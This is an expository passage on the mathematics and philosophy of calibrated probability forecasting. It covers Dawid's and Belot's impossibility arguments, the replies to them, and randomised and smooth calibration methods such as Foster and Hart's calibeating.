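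The Banach–Mazur game shows why the frequency of heads never settles down in a topologically typical sequence. On any turn, Player 2 can add a run of tails a hundred times as long as the whole record before it. After ten tosses, that means 1,000 tails in a row, which has probability $2^{-1000}$. Player 2 can still make this move because the run only has to be possible. On the next turn, Player 2 can add a run of heads that is again a hundred times as long as everything before it, and so on. If the tosses are replaced by dry and wet days, a typical sequence has infinitely many droughts a hundred times as long as all previous history, and infinitely many wet spells on the same scale.

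Probability depends on the prior. Zaffora Blando points out in *Pride and Probability* that a coin that lands heads a third of the time gives probability zero to a set of sequences to which a fair coin gives probability one. Belot is drawn to topology because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. But topology takes no account of how rare a continuation is, which is what a forecaster has to judge. Belot's theorem therefore doesn't show that miscalibration is likely. It does show that the forecaster's confidence in being calibrated, which Dawid's theorem establishes, comes entirely from the prior, since the space of possible sequences gives it no support.

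### Cromwell's rule

Dawid already doubted this confidence in 1982, without using topology. Coherence forbids bets that are certain to lose, but it allows a bet that can lose and can never win, as long as the loss has probability zero. For instance, a coherent forecaster should see nothing unfair in a bet that costs 1,000 pounds if the forecasts are miscalibrated in the long run and pays nothing otherwise.

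Some philosophers wanted a stricter principle that would rule out such bets. It implies that every possible event must have a probability above zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this requirement Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule cannot hold literally here because a prior can give positive probability to only countably many individual sequences, just as nobody can give positive probability to every point that a dart might hit. Dawid therefore proposed a weaker version that requires positive probability only for events that one cannot reasonably ignore.

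Every coherent forecaster must give miscalibration probability zero, even though real forecasters are often miscalibrated. Miscalibration therefore can't be ignored the way we ignore the possibility of a dart hitting one exact point, which also has probability zero. Dawid found his version of the rule compelling and wrote that "my confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken".

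Dawid suggested that forecasters treat their own priors as doctors treat a statistical system for diagnosis, which they use while it seems to work and modify or discard when its predictions go wrong. Since nobody sees an infinite record, forecasters would have to choose in advance an event to which the prior gives a probability close to zero, and reconsider the prior if that event happened. Dawid admitted that revising the prior in this way is incoherent and that nothing guarantees better calibration afterwards. Oakes's result confirms that there is no such guarantee, since it also covers systems that revise themselves.

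Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, turned this suggestion into a general philosophy of probability. He separates an "intellectual" universe of theories from a "physical" universe that is unaffected by them. "With probability 1" describes the forecaster's state of mind, which may be far from reality. Following Karl Popper, he treats a probability model as a theory to test against observation and to drop if it fails. On this view, Oakes's theorem is almost welcome, because a prior that was calibrated on every sequence could never fail a calibration test, so passing one would be no evidence in its favour.

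### Kadane's answer

In a comment on the 1982 paper, Kadane accepts the theorem but doesn't find it alarming. Coherence doesn't guarantee that a forecaster's beliefs describe the weather well, so Kadane sees no problem when a coherent forecaster turns out to be wrong.

Kadane also doubts that anyone could have the prior that the theorem assumes. To write it down, a forecaster would have to list everything that might ever bear on the weather, including meteorological theories not yet invented, and decide now how each would change every later forecast. The forecaster would also need a perfect memory. Kadane thinks someone who could do all this could reasonably be certain of being calibrated, because that amounts to believing that in the infinitely distant future they will have learned everything about the next day's rain except an irreducible element of chance.

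Kadane then asks which finite record should persuade such a forecaster that their forecasts are miscalibrated. Strictly speaking, none can, because no finite record constrains a limit. The forecaster has also already decided how to respond to every possible record, including the bad ones, and so has no reason to change anything when a bad one occurs.

This defends an ideal forecaster better than a real one. If no one can write down a complete prior, someone who revises their forecasts after a bad run may be repairing their incomplete prior rather than abandoning it. Dawid's advice to watch the record is then still sensible, but his charge of incoherence is much weaker. Kadane was also sceptical about the practical value of calibration. In the abstract of their paper, he and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

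Schervish went further and questioned whether calibration matters to induction at all. In a passage quoted in *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, a thread on the forum for the statistics program Stan, he says that the purpose of probabilistic induction is to learn what we can from the past and adjust our uncertainty accordingly, not to eventually work out what nature will do. On that view, a forecaster succeeds by using the evidence properly, even if the weather doesn't match the forecasts.

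### The charge of overconfidence

Belot grants that a practical statistician need not worry about this. He is criticizing the philosophical claim that rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating by conditioning. If it does, then rationality also requires people to be certain that they will succeed at a task while knowing that success is rare among the possibilities they are considering.

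He compares the case with a better-known result from the 1960s. David Freedman showed that when a statistician estimates the probabilities of a chance process with infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors fail to converge on the true probabilities for typical values of those probabilities, even though each prior assigns probability one to success. The usual lesson is to distrust badly behaved priors and choose a better one, which is possible in Freedman's problem because some priors succeed for every value. In forecasting, every prior fails on a typical sequence, so there is no better one to choose.

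Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, makes a similar but broader criticism ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Take a hypothesis about the whole sequence, such as that the rain will one day stop for good. By a standard theorem, a Bayesian is certain that the probability of the hypothesis will tend to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Suppose the prior is open-minded, meaning that after any record some continuation would raise the probability to at least 1/2 and another would bring it below 1/2. Player 2 can then force the probability up and down forever, so in a typical sequence it never converges. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

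Most of the published replies address this wider argument, but several apply to calibration too. Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that topological standards of modesty are self-defeating. A rule against giving probability one to a meagre set would forbid anyone to believe that a coin is fair. A rule that every meagre set must have probability zero would require an immodest certainty, before the first toss, that the frequency of heads will never converge. They propose instead that opinions are modest if they respond to new facts in ways that help rival scientists settle their disputes.

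Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never asked for such rules. On their reading, he holds only that some doubt about one's own success should be *permissible*, and that Bayesianism forbids it. A fair coin does not count against that weaker claim. They are more sympathetic to the objection that nobody has explained when or why confidence should follow topological typicality. The droughts described above make this a serious gap in Belot's case.

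Other replies change the Bayesian framework. Zaffora Blando lists proposals by Simon Huttegger, who would avoid distinguishing events that only infinitely many observations could tell apart, and by Brian Weatherson, who would replace the single prior with imprecise probabilities. She herself shows that for several natural classes of questions, convergence to the truth is topologically typical as well as certain under the prior, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not typical. Belot's theorem about calibration has no similar exceptions, because it covers every forecasting system.

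Nielsen and Stewart's preferred answer, which builds on work by Adam Elga, is to give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of incompatible events equals the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti objected that this rule excludes a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zeros to zero. If probabilities need only add up over finitely many events, every ticket can have probability zero even though one is certain to win.

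They prove that any prior can be modified to give probability one to every typical property of infinite sequences without changing its probabilities for finite records. Since daily forecasts depend only on finite records, this result and Belot's theorem together imply that two people could both announce the forecasts of Laplace's rule every day, even though one is certain of being calibrated in the long run and the other is certain of failing.

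These two people would still agree about any date fixed in advance. After $n$ days, the total error on the days with a forecast of at least 1/2 has variance at most $n/4$. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the probability of a large deviation, then shows that a total error of $n/10$ or more has probability at most $25/n$. For 10,000 days that is 0.25 percent, and the same bound holds for the days with lower forecasts. The pessimist is certain that errors on this scale will keep recurring forever, yet thinks the probability of finding one on day 10,000 is at most half a percent. Dawid suspected in 1982 that dropping countable additivity would not change his general conclusion, and for finite records he was right. Nielsen and Stewart's reply therefore answers Belot's charge, which concerns the infinite limit, but not Dawid's original worry about forecasters whose long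 but finite records turn out badly.

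## Which assumptions the impossibility needs

The adversarial sequence works because Nature knows each forecast before choosing the weather, and because the check separates forecasts just below 1/2 from forecasts of exactly 1/2. A forecaster who randomizes each forecast and keeps it secret until Nature has chosen can come as close to calibration as they like on every sequence. If the check replaces the sharp cutoff at 1/2 with a gradual one, even a deterministic forecaster can do this.

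### Randomised forecasting

Hiding a deterministic forecast doesn't help, because anyone with the rule and the record can calculate it. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster randomise. After each record, the rule gives a distribution over forecasts, such as 0.3 or 0.6 with equal probability, and the forecaster draws from it. The weather may depend on the rule, today's distribution and every past draw, but not on today's draw. They proved that some rule of this kind brings forecasts and frequencies as close together as one likes, whatever the weather.

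The calibration score measures how close they are. Suppose the forecaster uses a finite list of values, announces the value $d$ on $n(d)$ of the first $T$ days, and sees rain on a fraction $\bar y(d)$ of those days. The score is

$$K_T = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar y(d) - d\bigr|.$$

For example, suppose the forecast is 0.3 on 60 days, of which 40 percent are rainy, and 0.8 on another 40 days, of which 75 percent are rainy. The score is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. On the adversarial sequence, the score is always at least 1/2.

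The game theorist Sergiu Hart suggested a short proof of the theorem at a lecture in 1995 and wrote it out in full in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022).

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $k$ equal intervals and allow only their midpoints as forecasts, so that neighbouring forecasts are $1/k$ apart. Fix the number of days at $T = k^3$. Nature and the forecaster now play a finite game, in which Nature wants a high score and the forecaster a low one.
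2. Suppose the forecaster knows Nature's strategy, including any randomisation in it. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain each day and announce the nearest midpoint, which is wrong by at most $1/(2k)$.
3. Chance adds a further error. On the days with forecast $d$, the expected gap between the number of wet days and the sum of their probabilities is at most about $\sqrt{n(d)}/2$. The total over all midpoints is largest when each occurs on $T/k$ days, and then comes to $\sqrt{kT}/2$. Dividing by $T = k^3$ gives $1/(2k)$, so the expected score is at most $1/k$.
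4. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, if the forecaster can hold the expected score to $1/k$ against any strategy known in advance, then a single randomised strategy holds it to $1/k$ against all of them.

With ten possible forecasts, 1,000 days are enough for an expected score of 0.1.

The last step is surprising because, as Hart points out, "for every strategy there is a reply" does not normally imply "there is one reply to every strategy", just as every child having a mother doesn't mean all children have the same mother. The step is valid here because the game is finite and the players can randomise. Foster and Vohra had a technical report by 1991, but according to Hart, many journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

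The minimax theorem shows that a good strategy exists but does not provide one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple explicit rule, which can be used to forecast rain. The forecaster chooses among the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The error of each value is the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it, minus the value itself. This error cannot be negative at 0 or positive at 1. If some value has an error of zero, or has never been used, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring values where it has rained too often at the lower one and too seldom at the higher one. The forecaster chooses between them with probabilities that make the two errors cancel.

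Suppose it has rained on 46 percent of the days with forecast 0.4 and on 48 percent of the days with forecast 0.5. The errors are 0.06 and −0.02, so the forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. Rain would improve the record at 0.5, and a dry day would improve the record at 0.4. The weather can't depend on which value the forecaster draws, so neither rain nor a dry day reliably makes the record worse.

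A randomised forecaster can also meet stricter calibration requirements. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), describes a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that such a forecaster can satisfy any countable list of selection rules on every sequence. The list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out.

### What Nature may know

The proof fails at step 2 if Nature sees the draw. The probability of rain is then a function $f$ of the forecast, so a forecaster who wants to announce the true probability must find a number $x$ with $f(x) = x$, and Oakes chose an $f$ for which no such $x$ exists. Nature can also make it rain whenever the drawn number is below 1/2, which keeps the score at or above 1/2 whatever distribution the forecaster uses.

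Weather forecasts don't need to be kept secret, because real weather does not react to them. Secrecy matters when the people who read a forecast also decide the outcome, as depositors do when someone forecasts a bank run.

Even if the draw stays secret, Nature can keep the error from vanishing when the forecasts lie on a fixed grid. V'yugin considered forecasters whose possible forecasts are always at least Δ apart, such as those who round to whole percentages (Δ = 0.01). Nature uses only the distribution of the forecast. If the forecast is more likely than not to be above 1/2, Nature makes the day dry, and otherwise it makes it rain.

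Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, so that Δ is 0.02, and the day is dry. The low forecast contributes an expected error of −0.245 and the high forecast −0.255, a difference of 0.01, or Δ/2. On a wet day the contributions are 0.255 and 0.245, with the same difference. V'yugin shows that Nature can always ensure a difference of at least Δ/2 per day. The total error on either the low or the high forecasts, divided by the number of days, must therefore reach Δ/4, or come arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

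This agrees with Foster and Vohra's theorem, because their guarantee on a fixed grid is only approximate. With forecasts $1/k$ apart, the minimax strategy keeps the expected score to at most $1/k$, and V'yugin's Nature keeps pushing the score back up to about $1/(4k)$. For whole percentages, that leaves an error between a quarter of a percentage point and one percentage point. To make the error vanish, the forecaster has to use ever finer grids as the record grows.

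### Continuous reactions and continuous bets

Oakes's function $f$ has to be discontinuous. If $f$ is continuous, so is $f(x) - x$, which is at least 0 when $x = 0$ and at most 0 when $x = 1$. It therefore equals 0 at some $x$, and if a forecaster announces that $x$ every day, the probability of rain is exactly $x$. For example, if the jump in Oakes's function were replaced with a steep straight line that falls from 1 at $x = 0.5$ to 0.49 at $x = 0.51$, the forecaster could announce about 0.5096 every day and be calibrated.

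That forecaster would need to know $f$. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, avoid this by making the check continuous instead of Nature. A bettor first announces a continuous function $S(p)$, the number of rain tickets they will buy at each possible price $p$, with negative numbers for sales. The forecaster then announces $p$, Nature chooses $y$, and the bettor gains $S(p)(y - p)$. The forecaster can always prevent a gain:

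- If $S(p) = 0$ for some $p$, announce that $p$, and the bettor makes no bet.
- If $S$ is positive everywhere, announce 1. The bettor pays 1 for tickets that pay at most 1.
- If $S$ is negative everywhere, announce 0. The bettor gives tickets away for nothing.

A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so these cases cover every possibility. The bettor's capital never grows, even if Nature sees the forecast. The argument does not apply to the bettor who doubled their money on the adversarial sequence, because their function jumps. With capital $K$, they buy almost $2K$ tickets at prices just below 1/2 and sell $2K$ at exactly 1/2, so they bet at every price.

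To turn this into a forecasting system, one writes a calibration check as a bet that makes money if the check fails. If the bettor tests only whether the average error is zero, the forecaster can announce 1 whenever there has been more rain than forecast and 0 whenever there has been less. The total error then never exceeds 1, but the forecasts are silly because every one is a certainty. Vovk and colleagues therefore combine many bets, each focused on a narrow range of forecasts. In their simplified version, the forecaster announces a $p$ at which the past errors cancel, counting errors made at forecasts near $p$ more heavily.

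They tried this on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the coin tosses, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, the forecasts dropped fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule averages over the whole record and would still give about 1/4 after 1,000 zeros. On the adversarial sequence, the forecasts tend to 1/2. They still fail high-low calibration, but no continuous check can detect which side of 1/2 they are on.

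*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) treats continuity and randomisation within one framework. The example of the bettor who doubled their money shows how the two are connected. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. The bettor buys about $1.96K$ tickets at 0.49 and sells the same number at 0.51. Whether it rains or not, the bettor has an even chance of gaining $K$ or losing $0.96K$, so their expected gain is about 2 percent of their capital instead of a certain 100 percent. With forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501, the expected gain would fall to about 0.2 percent. Randomising averages the bet across the jump, much as a continuous function would smooth the jump out.

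### Smooth calibration

*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) builds this tolerance into the calibration score. In its example, the forecast chance of rain is 30.01 percent on 200 days, 10 of them wet, and 29.99 percent on another 100 days, 80 of them wet. The ordinary score treats the two forecasts separately and comes to about 0.33, which is very bad. But it rained on 90 of the 300 days, exactly 30 percent, and the difference between the two forecasts is too small for anyone to act on.

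The smoothed score compares each day with all the others, giving most weight to days with similar forecasts. One possible weight for day $j$, seen from day $i$, is

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|p_j - p_i|}{\delta}\right),$$

which is 1 for equal forecasts and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of δ. For each day $i$, one takes the weighted frequency of rain and the weighted average forecast, and the score is the average difference between them.

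Foster and Hart prove that for any target above zero, and any limit on how steeply the weights may fall, some deterministic system keeps the smoothed score below the target from some day on, for every sequence. This holds even if Nature sees each forecast before choosing. The system needs only a fixed number of past days and a finite list of possible forecasts. Against the adversarial Nature, for example, one can forecast 50.01 percent on odd days and 49.99 percent on even days. The odd days are then dry and the even days wet, so half the days are wet and every forecast is close to 1/2.

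Smooth calibration protects people who change their behavior gradually as the forecast crosses a threshold, but not those who use an exact cutoff. In this example, someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 would carry it on every dry day and get soaked on every wet one. Someone who tosses a coin when the forecast is close to 1/2 would be wrong only half the time. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart argue that switching gradually does little harm, because the two choices have about the same expected loss near the threshold.

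### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually state rates for the total error, which is $T$ times the calibration score. Hart's proof gives a total of order $T^{2/3}$. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to lower that exponent, by an unspecified amount. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an algorithm that beats $T^{2/3}$ in a practical amount of computing time, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, about 0.66294. The best lower bound, by Dagan and colleagues, is of order $T^{0.54389}$, so the true exponent is still unknown. For smooth calibration, existing methods already achieved order $\sqrt T$, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth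 Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proved that no forecaster can do better. It also cites an explicit deterministic system by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues whose forecasts over $T$ days become perfectly calibrated after changes that add up to at most $2\sqrt T + 1$. Over a million days, that is an average change of about 0.002 per forecast.

### What guaranteed calibration is worth

None of these methods requires any knowledge of the weather, so a good calibration record is weak evidence of expertise. Other tests have the same problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and that anyone who announces the true probabilities is very likely to pass. An ignorant forecaster can very probably pass any such test by randomising, whatever the weather.

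Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, propose judging forecasters by the Brier score, the average of $(y_i - p_i)^2$, for which lower is better. It is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement part measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast. Their example is weather that alternates between wet and dry:

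| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |

Perfect forecasts and a constant forecast of 1/2 are both calibrated. The forecaster in the last row is not calibrated, but has recognised the pattern and has a much better Brier score than the forecaster who always says 1/2.

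Foster and Hart show how to correct such a forecaster without losing the expertise. Their method replaces each announced value with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same value. In the example, the corrected forecasts are 1 on every wet day and 0 on every dry day once each original value has occurred. They call this "calibeating" because it beats the original Brier score by that score's calibration part. The result holds for every sequence, apart from an error of at most $m(\ln T + 1)/T$, where $m$ is the number of different values the original forecaster uses and $T$ is the number of days. For 11 values and 10,000 days, the error is at most about 0.011.

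This is the correction that Dawid found sensible but incoherent. A coherent forecaster is certain that it will not improve the forecasts in the long run. Foster and Hart's theorem shows that applying it anyway barely worsens the Brier score if the forecaster is right, and removes the whole calibration part of the score if the forecaster is wrong. That is a strong practical reason to apply the correction, whether or not it is coherent.

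The corrected forecasts are still deterministic, so some sequence makes them miscalibrated too. Foster and Hart also give a randomised method that calibeats the original forecaster and is itself calibrated, up to the width of its grid. Achieving calibration while preserving another forecaster's accuracy is harder than achieving calibration alone. According to *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026), reducing the calibration error to ε while adding at most ε² to the original forecaster's squared loss takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ days.

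Calibration is also useful to people who act on forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that if forecasts are calibrated, someone who treats each one as the true probability and chooses the best action has no regret in the long run, meaning they could not have done noticeably better by always taking some other action after a given forecast. This holds for every decision problem with bounded gains and losses.

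Calibration under the Brier score implies calibration under every bounded proper scoring rule, which is a bounded penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by announcing the true probability. Calibeating does not always carry over, as Foster and Hart show by constructing two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under another standard rule. To calibeat under all bounded proper rules at once, they group the days by both the original and the new forecast, and use a randomised method that calibeats this finer grouping. Simply replacing forecasts with past frequencies still works for every proper rule whose penalties change at a limited rate as the forecast changes.
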